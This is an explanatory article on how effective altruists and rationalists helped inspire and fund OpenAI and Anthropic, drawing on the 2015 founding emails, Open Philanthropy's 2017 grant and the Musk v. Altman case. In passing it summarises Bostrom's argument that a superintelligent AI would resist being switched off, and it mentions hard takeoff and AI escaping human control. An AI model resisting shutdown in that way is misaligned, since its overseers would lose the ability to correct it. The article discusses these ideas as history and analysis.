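# Effective altruists, the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and whether new labs sped up AI

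## What is the dispute about, and who are the effective altruists?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. Part of the movement treats the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as one of its main causes. Effective altruists, and other people worried about that danger, helped to inspire, fund, staff and govern OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are frontier labs, meaning organisations that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

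The charge is that people who warned about AI helped to create the companies now racing to build it. *The Economist* made it in an October 2026 editorial, *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, which the Hindustan Times reprinted. The editorial argued that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed that people who understood the dangers should control the technology, and that by adding labs, and so competition, they "probably accelerated" its progress. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, insiders who worked on the online forum LessWrong, had made a harsher criticism in 2023, in a passage that the economist Tyler Cowen quoted in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*. They wrote that their own circles had played a substantial role in founding OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind (now Google's AI lab), and that they would prefer a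 world with none of the three. They also suspected a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines" (the dates by which people expect AI to reach its major milestones). They acknowledged a good deal of uncertainty.

The movement's critics in Washington accuse it of nearly the opposite. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, describes a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations that push for tougher regulation, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Both complaints could be true, since the same person can help start a lab and later campaign to slow it down.

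### From a drowning child to rogue AI

Puel (2026), in *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, asks how a method for judging anti-poverty work came to matter to AI companies. Accounts usually start with a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) restates his argument that anyone who passed a child drowning in a shallow pond would go in, even if it ruined their shoes. He compares this to the position of people in rich countries, any of whom can save lives by paying for cheap measures such as malaria nets. The argument also assumes that distance makes no moral difference. Anyone who accepts that premise then has to work out which gift does the most good.

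Two organisations set out to answer that question, founded in 2007 and 2009 according to an explainer by the news agency AFP in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to launch the first, GiveWell, which estimates how much good a charity does; earlier ratings had looked at things like overheads and executive pay. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched the second, Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income. A sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, extended the approach to careers. The name "effective altruism" came after all three. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), MacAskill emailed the 80,000 Hours team in October 2011 to ask for something better than "do-gooder".

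MacAskill considers the founding idea nearly uncontroversial. He told Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* that people confuse it with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. He thinks the serious disagreement is about which causes, charities and careers are best.

Karen Hao's *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), describes a calculation MacAskill published in 2013 that compares a graduate who takes a charity job with one who gets rich and donates. The graduate in the charity job produces one unit of good. The donor produces 20, by paying for two charity workers at organisations ten times as cost-effective as the first graduate's. But half of the first graduate's unit would have happened anyway (presumably because somebody else would have filled the post), which leaves half a unit, so the donor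 does 40 times as much good. MacAskill thought his figures conservative, but Hao calls them arbitrary. The whole dispute depends on this discount for what would have happened anyway, which critics now ask effective altruists to apply to AI labs.

Effective altruists came to AI through the way they choose causes. They look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected, and they compare options by expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. In a 2018 TED talk, MacAskill said that he and others had converged on three priorities: global health, factory farming and existential risk, which included pandemics, nuclear war and AI that escapes human control. If a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it saves about 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion or so people now alive. Counting a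 trillion future people as well raises the figure to more than a million. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) described longtermism, the view that such future people should weigh heavily in what we do now, as "a growing strain" of the movement.

*The Economist* objects that nobody can evaluate calculations of this kind because they multiply so many unknowns together, and that in a crude calculation even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs the needs of people alive today. This is a fair objection to how effective altruists set priorities, but it is not relevant to whether they sped up AI.

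In 2011 GiveWell formed a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The partners later named it Open Philanthropy. It became an independent organisation in 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving. Hao cites estimates that funding for EA-backed AI safety research exceeded $100 million in each of 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that a year over the previous seven years. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in the Khaleej Times article that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that global health has received much more money for many years. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey of the movement's members that found an average age of 32, with more than two-thirds of respondents male and 70 per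 cent leaning left.

### Rationalists and the AI safety community

The rationalist community is a network that took up AI earlier than the effective altruists did. It formed online, where its main forum is LessWrong, around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. Many people belong to both groups, and both like to argue in probabilities and believe that preventing extinction should be among the highest priorities. But being a rationalist doesn't require giving a tenth of one's income to charity, and many people who give that much have no opinion about superintelligence.

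The AI safety community is wider than either, and includes the researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, whatever brought them to the subject. It is badly divided over the labs, and some of the labs' most severe critics belong to the communities accused in this dispute. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to halt frontier development. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she told Shapira that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, posted on the effective altruists' own forum, argues against the familiar excuse that if one careful company stops, another will build the same thing.

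Assigning credit or blame requires keeping these groups apart, as DeepMind's history shows. Its founders started it in 2010, a year before MacAskill's colleagues went looking for a name for their movement. If ideas about dangerous AI shaped DeepMind, they can hardly have come from effective altruism as an organised force. The rationalists and other early writers on AI risk are better candidates. Habryka and Pace kept the groups apart, naming AI alignment ideas (ideas about how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), the EA community and the rationality community separately. *The Economist* named only effective altruists, and the only labs it named were OpenAI and Anthropic.

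Individuals are harder to classify than companies, and their affiliations are harder to establish than their actions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he is not part of the movement. But Karnofsky was once Amodei's roommate and is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, counts Amodei among the very first effective altruists and calls the company "basically an EA organization". With a label that broad, everything Anthropic does would count as the work of effective altruism.

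### Four degrees of involvement

Four kinds of act tie a person to a lab, running roughly from the loosest to the closest.

- Influence: the person's writing or conversation changed what a founder believed or wanted.
- Funding: the person or organisation gave money to the lab or invested in it.
- A governing seat: the person held a vote on a board or similar body with formal power over the lab.
- Founding or working in a lab: the person started it or joined its staff.

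Influence is the hardest to measure. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who wrote a book on DeepMind, told Mounk that the company's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. He also said that the early talks between Elon Musk and Sam Altman about OpenAI in 2015 were all about being safer than DeepMind. This is good evidence that safety was a motive, but much weaker evidence that it was a necessary one, since founders of AI companies usually have several motives.

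Funding is better documented. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is the best-known case, and Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, reports that EA donors financed the founding of Anthropic. But money from one investor buys the same computers as money from another, so we can infer little about a contribution's effect from its size without knowing who else was ready to provide the money.

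Formal power over a lab can also be weaker than it looks. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, two of the four directors who voted to remove him had EA connections, as Mint's *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* describes. More than 700 of about 770 employees called for his return, and within a week he had his job back and both directors were leaving the board.

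Forlini reports that many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. One career can span more than one degree. According to the introduction to Christiano's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. While on the staff, he co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The introduction credits that method with making ChatGPT possible. So a person who works on safety may still have advanced capabilities (what AI systems can do).

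### Acceleration, and three claims that need separate evidence

Acceleration means that a capability arrived earlier than it would have without a given action. The counterfactual is what would have happened without a given person, grant or company. Suppose a lab releases a model in 2022 and, without the lab, a rival would have released an equally capable one in 2024. The lab brought that capability forward by two years. If the rival would have released its model in the same month as the lab, the lab would have brought nothing forward, even if its staff did all the work themselves and did it brilliantly.

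The same subtraction works for a grant. If, without the grant, the lab would have found the money elsewhere and released its model three months later, the grant sped up the release by three months, even if the lab itself sped up progress by two years. Nobody can observe when the rival would have released its model, so any estimate of acceleration depends on a judgement about what the rival was able and willing to do. Most of the disagreement comes from that judgement.

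These terms make it possible to separate three claims that people on both sides tend to treat as one: that effective altruists mattered to the labs, that the labs sped up AI, and that the speed-up did net harm.

Whether effective altruists were necessary to a lab's founding is a separate question from whether that lab sped up AI. If Anthropic would never have existed without EA money, but OpenAI and Google would have released equally good models on the same dates without Anthropic, then the movement would be responsible for the company but not for any acceleration. OpenAI, on the other hand, might have brought AI forward by years while the effective altruists around it made no difference, because Musk and the other backers would have gone ahead without them.

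A speed-up is also not necessarily harmful. Cowen accepts that these communities had remarkable influence on the founding of the labs and congratulates them on it. He also thinks that interest in funding AI safety depends on AI progress, so slower progress would have meant less interest. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested in OpenAI, treated delay as the harm when he complained, after Altman's dismissal, that the directors' attachment to effective altruism could have set back the technology's benefits. Someone who fears AI may still judge that having a careful company at the front is worth losing some months to faster progress. To show net harm, a critic has to establish how the lost time would have been used and weigh that against whatever the labs' presence gained.

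Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A grant record can show that money changed hands, but not when a rival's model came out. Even a good estimate of how much AI sped up would not settle whether that made the world worse. *The Economist* stated without qualification that effective altruists had a part in starting the labs, but qualified the claim of acceleration with "probably". Habryka and Pace covered all three claims in two sentences and included their doubts.

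### Main events, 2010 to 2026

- 2010: founding of DeepMind
- 2011: start of the partnership that became Open Philanthropy
- 2015: founding of OpenAI
- 2017: Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI
- 2020: release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3
- 2021: founding of Anthropic
- November 2022: collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried; release of ChatGPT
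- Early 2023: release of Claude
- November 2023: dismissal and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI
- September 2026: Dario Amodei's essay in favour of a slower pace of AI development
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's first day of trading on the Nasdaq

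## How did fear of AI lead to the founding of OpenAI?

OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to DeepMind, which had itself grown out of circles worried about AI. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed computer games, founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher, and Mustafa Suleyman, an entrepreneur. Legg popularised the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He also connected Hassabis to a scene that included Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, according to *Book Review*, a Substack post about *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

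### DeepMind's first backers

Hassabis and Legg found an early backer through that scene. They met Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, around the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran with Thiel's support. Thiel invested the same year. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the same biography, he was comfortable investing partly because it went against conventional opinion. By late 2012 he thought DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream, and he didn't invest again.

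Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, that AI could be catastrophic. Tallinn invested in DeepMind partly to have some say in how carefully the company worked, and he also sat on its board. Musk bought a stake too.

People in or near the rationalist community gave DeepMind an introduction, money and a director at a time when effective altruism barely existed. That early money was probably harder to replace than anything that came later, because few investors in 2010 would have considered a company that aimed at AGI. By 2014, both Google and Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind.

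### Musk's break with DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Musk had bragged about his stake in DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, which may have prompted Google's interest. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind himself, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power, and it was doubtful that Musk could have raised the money without Thiel.

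Musk took this badly. He began calling Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game called Evil Genius that Hassabis had once worked on. He also fell out with Page, who had told him that worrying about AI replacing humanity was "speciesist".

In the same year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would pursue whatever goal it had, and would tend to resist being switched off because that would stop it from achieving the goal. He also argued that a machine might become that powerful before anyone had worked out how to give it a safe goal. Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn had co-founded with the physicist Max Tegmark, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI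 researchers and safety writers. Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research that month.

But fear of AI alone was not enough to make anyone start a second lab. Bostrom had warned that competing projects might skimp on safety to stay ahead, so Hassabis hoped to gather the best scientists into a single team, like the Manhattan Project. For a time he treated Musk as an ally. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. According to Mallaby, Hassabis believed that they listened to his plans and then used what they had heard to double-cross him. This is largely Hassabis's side of the story, but it fits what came out in court a decade later. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the trial revealed Google's role in the founding, since OpenAI aimed to surpass Google,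 which then led the field.

Bostrom's argument led Musk to start a rival lab only because he also believed that the people leading AI development could not be trusted. He seems to have formed that belief from his dealings with Page and Hassabis, much more than from anything the AI safety community had written.

### The emails of 2015

Musk later sued OpenAI, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. OpenAI published others in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles both sets in order on LessWrong.

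On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator (YC), wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn startup-like pay if it worked. He added that the project would obviously comply with all regulation and aggressively support it. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation".

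If AI is coming regardless, it matters who builds it, and anyone who distrusts Google has a reason to want another lab to win. But that justifies starting a new lab only if doing so won't make Google move faster, or if a better winner is worth the added speed. Neither Altman nor Musk raised this issue.

By 24 June, Altman had proposed a plan to Musk. The mission was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman called the version of the future that seemed safest. Safety should be "a first-class requirement". He wanted to start with seven to ten people and keep their financial rewards unconnected to what they built, to reduce their conflict of interest. A foundation would own the technology, and when it wasn't obvious how to use it for the good of the world, Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide. Altman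 also had a letter about AI regulation, which he proposed to hold back until the lab was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

Moskovitz is the closest link in these emails between the organised EA movement and the founding, because he and Cari Tuna were already the movement's largest funders. His name did not stay in the plan for long. On 20 November Altman described a board of himself, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher they were recruiting, with two outsiders to be chosen later by majority vote. The emails don't show whether anyone had asked Moskovitz.

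That message contained the year's most concrete safety measure, a proposed bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. Musk replied that he wanted the lab to be independent of YC and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably work better, but he did not address the safety measure. OpenAI (2024) published this reply to show that Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure from the beginning. OpenAI was a defendant in his lawsuit at the time, but the wording is the same in both collections.

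Two days later, Greg Brockman, who was putting the team together, sent Musk a draft of the announcement. Musk thought that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and told him to announce a commitment of $1 billion. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide", he wrote. Gold and Delouya put his eventual contribution at $38 million, and Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) puts it at over $44 million, both less than 5 per cent of the $1 billion. The guarantee may have helped the lab more than the cash did, because it let a handful of people present themselves as a serious competitor before they had the money.

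OpenAI and DeepMind were certainly competing for staff. On 11 December, the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers" and had been cornering people at the field's main conference. The founding team had accepted salaries of $175,000, and OpenAI raised them by $100,000 the day after the launch. One member, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year. Altman reported that the team felt great and was saying that DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

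Altman had good reason to give Musk a cheerful report. Still, the gap in pay suggests that belief in the mission helped OpenAI hire people it could not otherwise have afforded. If so, ideas about AI risk made it cheaper to enter the field, as well as influencing the founders' intentions.

### Scott Alexander's objection, and Sutskever's reply

The first public criticism of OpenAI from within the rationalist community came less than a week after its launch. On 17 December 2015 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex many rationalists read, published "Should AI Be Open?". OpenAI had promised to spread AI as widely as possible, so that no company or government could monopolise it. Alexander worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI that reaches a certain level then improves too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake. If a safe AI is also harder to build than an unsafe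 one, he argued, publishing the research helps whoever is least careful, because that person can skip the difficult part and finish first. Spreading AI widely is therefore a poor defence if a single reckless builder can cause a disaster, even though it works well against a monopolist.

On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is omitted from the published emails sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay. The correspondent told him that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might well increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders Altman, Sutskever and Brockman.

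Sutskever replied within 50 minutes and accepted much of the criticism. He summarised the hard-takeoff scenario and conceded that OpenAI ought to become "less open" as powerful AI came nearer. He said the company's name meant that people should share in the benefits of AI once it was built, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment in the short term and possibly the medium term. Musk answered "Yup" to Sutskever's message.

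Sutskever's reply mostly leaves Alexander's problem unsolved. He gave no test for when the lab should stop sharing its research and didn't say who would decide, and the lab could not take back what it had already published. His reason for sharing research until then was to help with hiring rather than safety.

Brockman gave a more public version in March, in answers to a *Wired* fact-checker that he first ran past Musk. He wrote that giving away the research was the best approach for now, but that in the longer term it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. So the founders did not conceal that they might later stop sharing their research, though Brockman did not mention recruitment. He also argued for wide distribution because many AI agents of roughly equal ability could keep a bad one in check. That would reassure someone who feared a monopoly, but it does not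 answer Alexander's objection, because in a hard takeoff one agent would pull ahead of the others before they could check it.

### Musk's alarm in February 2016

Ten weeks after the launch, Musk was worried about losing. On 19 February he wrote that the probability of DeepMind creating what he called "a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it might not pass 50 per cent within two to three years, but would likely pass 10 per cent. He wanted a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months, to show talented people in the field that OpenAI was serious. Sutskever replied more calmly that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that large clusters of computers helped but mattered less than top people. He thought a respectable result was feasible in Musk's time frame, but a result that changed the field would take longer.

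Three days later, Brockman asked how much to offer new recruits, and Musk told him to offer more. Musk said they would either get the best people in the world or be beaten by DeepMind. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind win would be really bad news, given what he saw as its philosophy of "one mind to rule the world".

Musk's estimate was much too high, since DeepMind had built nothing of the kind by 2019. He had defended erring on the high side, writing that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That rule is sensible for most businesses but worrying for anyone who fears a race. If two labs overestimate each other, both will move faster than they need to, and each will take the other's hurry as proof that it was right.

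The emails are strong evidence that OpenAI's founders felt they were racing and wanted the lab to move quickly, but they can't show whether this haste made any AI capability arrive sooner. The founders also didn't avoid big technology companies for long. In September 2016, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman sent Musk terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of compute in exchange for $10 million and OpenAI's advice on what to deploy in Microsoft's cloud.

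### How much of this was effective altruism?

The evidence that effective altruists were involved in founding OpenAI is strongest for influence. The release rule in the bylaws, the insistence on safety and the fear of an AI that nobody controls were all familiar from Bostrom and the rationalists before him. Musk, whose guarantee made the project credible, had publicly endorsed Bostrom's book and paid for safety research.

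There is much less evidence of the other degrees of involvement. Musk was the main guarantor of OpenAI's funding, and the organised movement made its large contribution only in 2017, through Open Philanthropy's grant. Moskovitz was on one list of proposed governors but not on the next. When the founders discussed whom to hire, they considered candidates' talent, pay and competing offers, but never whether anyone belonged to the movement. The term "effective altruism" does not appear in the emails from the founding period.

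That absence is limited evidence, because people who start companies mostly talk rather than write. These emails also became public through a lawsuit over a nonprofit structure, and nobody chose them to document intellectual influences. Even so, if the movement had organised the founding, the emails would probably show more sign of it than one name on a list. *The Economist*'s statement that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI is therefore a rather poor description of 2015. Habryka and Pace, who treated the groups as separate, described the founding better.

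### Did the AI safety community create OpenAI?

The physicist Michael Nielsen has suggested that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI was the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI, and so the speeding up of AI. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, relayed that view in an interview without endorsing it, and said he had not seen the effective altruism community grapple with it much. In 2026 people on LessWrong were still debating whether it is "as if" the AI safety community had created OpenAI.

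The case that effective altruists in effect founded OpenAI starts with Musk, who took AI seriously in large part because of Bostrom and the people around him. Altman and Brockman then won Musk over by arguing that Hassabis could not be trusted with AGI. Brockman still sounded like a safety advocate in 2018, when he urged Musk to put more effort into the problem of control because it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died. One objection is that influencing a founder is different from founding an organization, and that what Bostrom's readers do is not his doing. The claim would hold only if Musk was in some sense acting for the effective altruist community.

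Defenders of the phrase point to Tegmark, who had raised $10 million from Musk for the Future of Life Institute. In *Life 3.0* (2017), he counted the creation of OpenAI among recent encouraging developments. On this view, the community can't treat OpenAI as the work of outsiders if leading members welcomed the lab and its chief backer was one of their own donors.

This seems to me to establish part of a shared responsibility and not much about cause.

 

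Tegmark praised OpenAI two years after its launch, so his praise could not have helped bring about its founding. Alexander's essay shows that the community was also divided from the start.

Opponents of the phrase argue that much the same thing would have happened anyway. AI was going to matter whether or not anyone worried about it, and a market economy would eventually have produced several firms competing to build it. Their founders would still have claimed good motives, though someone might have had to pitch the billionaires differently. On this view, the AI safety community helped create OpenAI, but its help was not necessary.

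This objection has some merit, since DeepMind already had large competitors. Sutskever estimated, in figures OpenAI published, that in July 2017 Google's other AI lab had around 100,000 GPUs (the chips that train AI models), Facebook's had 15,000 to 20,000, and OpenAI had 600. But people who raise the objection usually admit that the rival might have appeared at a different time, and that timing determines whether AI sped up. If a lab like OpenAI would otherwise have started in 2018, the people who inspired Musk may have brought the race forward even though it would have happened without them. Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong *Book review* disputes this, arguing that his own account suggests Altman and Musk started it.

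The AI safety community arguably supplied much of the motive for founding OpenAI, while Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever supplied the plan, the funding pledges and the staff. Whether that motive was essential depends on how soon another billionaire would have been willing to fund a similar lab, which nobody knows.

### What Musk v. Altman settled

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had "stolen a charity" by adding a for-profit arm. The founding emails were central to his case. According to Law360, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called them "highly suggestive" in March 2025 but held that they did not by themselves show he was likely to win. She considered it a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust.

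No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding promises. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland found unanimously that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gives the time limit as three years, and the jurors concluded that Musk had known of the conduct he complained about as early as 2021. Timing came first on the verdict form, and jurors were to skip the remaining questions if the claims were late, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. A ruling on the merits would have concerned what the founders owed a donor, and would have provided little evidence about who inspired them or whether they sped up AI.

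Musk said he would appeal. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which would have let him appeal without waiting for the rest of the case. As of 10 August, according to Mondaq, she had not granted the request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported that she had appointed a retired federal judge in July to mediate. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only his stated intention to appeal.

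Two other disputes are easy to confuse with this one. In July, Musk's AI company xAI gave notice of an appeal against OpenAI in a trade secrets case, according to Blumberg in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. On 15 March 2027, a Texas jury is due to hear an antitrust suit that Musk's companies brought against OpenAI over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone.

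## What did Open Philanthropy's $30 million and its board seat at OpenAI change?

In March 2017, fifteen months after OpenAI's launch, the largest funder in effective altruism, Open Philanthropy, announced that it had recommended a $30 million grant to the lab, paid at $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal.

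### The reasoning in 2017

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to a lab outside universities and government that employed top researchers, advanced the state of the art and was openly trying to build transformative AI. This meant AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fit that description. It hoped the partnership would help it make safety research more respectable, improve career prospects for safety researchers and understand the field better. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems.

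Open Philanthropy knew the sum would surprise people. It explained that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to pay a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect.

Open Philanthropy correctly forecast that OpenAI would be important. But in its published case for the grant, it did not discuss whether the money might help OpenAI build dangerous systems sooner. It noted that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art, and counted this in the lab's favour. It may have considered the risk privately, since it also wrote that explaining its full thinking would be prohibitively difficult.

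Open Philanthropy discussed a disagreement with OpenAI about openness. It thought OpenAI's original plan to spread AI widely could either reduce the danger or increase it, for example if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secure. Its sources included Scott Alexander's essay. By 2017 OpenAI had published more cautious statements, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. The grant can't be credited with that change, because Sutskever had already conceded the point to his co-founders in January 2016.

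Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In the same announcement, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers. It didn't say which advisers, and it also consulted other labs and safety organisations.

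A funder looking for a partner inside a lab has good reason to choose a lab where it already trusts people, and Open Philanthropy said existing relationships would help the two organisations communicate. These ties don't make the grant a favour to friends, but outsiders could hardly treat it as an independent judgement of OpenAI.

### Ben Hoffman's objection

Some people thought $30 million was a bargain for a board seat because it was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Ben Hoffman (2017) disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously public backing for its claim to be a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

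Hoffman was mainly worried about newcomers. Someone deciding a year later where to put resources would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and take that as an endorsement. If Open Philanthropy also funded the other safety organisations, and had not spoken out about OpenAI's problems, the newcomer would take the endorsement as a consensus.

One reader replied that OpenAI did not need such backing, since it already had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted. Another pointed out that pledged money is not yet available to spend, so $30 million might be a much larger share of what OpenAI could actually use. Hoffman, who objected to the grant whether or not the money mattered, answered that in that case it had substantially scaled up an organisation he believed was increasing the risk from AI.

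Hoffman's two objections don't cover every possibility. A grant could slightly enlarge a lab, slightly endorse it, and still buy a board vote whose value outweighs both effects. OpenAI may also have wanted Karnofsky's advice, which Hoffman thought was probably part of the reason. But he was right that the grant came with an endorsement, because Open Philanthropy said publicly that OpenAI's leaders seemed "highly value-aligned" with it. Nobody has shown that the endorsement brought OpenAI recruits or donors it wouldn't otherwise have had.

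Any such benefit was temporary. In September 2023 OpenAI told a journalist that none of its board members were effective altruists, according to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023). By then Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, had damaged its reputation, and OpenAI evidently wanted some distance from it.

### Would OpenAI have found the money anyway?

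The grant did not create OpenAI, which was already more than a year old. On the effective altruists' forum, a commenter who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky said there was "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. A copy of the forum lists the comment under Dustin Moskovitz's name. If that is right, the commenter funded the grant, and is unusually well informed but far from neutral.

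The commenter thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so done its 2019 fundraising and created its for-profit arm earlier. Alternatively, the first backers might have given more. Altman's attitude at the time had been that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join but didn't have to. The commenter even hoped that the grant had slowed things down, which is possible because an earlier for-profit arm could have taken investors' money earlier.

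Another forum user replied that a lab's runway (the time before its money runs out) affects which experiments it can try. If an expensive experiment produces nothing impressive, researchers can abandon the approach or pay to run it again with different settings, and their choice may depend on how much money they have left.

The user compared this to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for a super impressive model. The chance of at least one win in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so $30 million on its own buys a 26 per cent chance. How much it adds depends on the lab's other money:

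| Other money available | Chance of a win without the grant | Chance with the grant |
|---|---|---|
| $38 million | 32% | 50% |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% |
| $1 billion | over 99.99% | about a thousandth of a point higher |

The odds in the table are invented, and real research has no fixed odds, but the table shows why the two sides disagree. The grant hardly mattered if OpenAI could have drawn on the pledged $1 billion, but it could have mattered a good deal if OpenAI had only what donors eventually gave.

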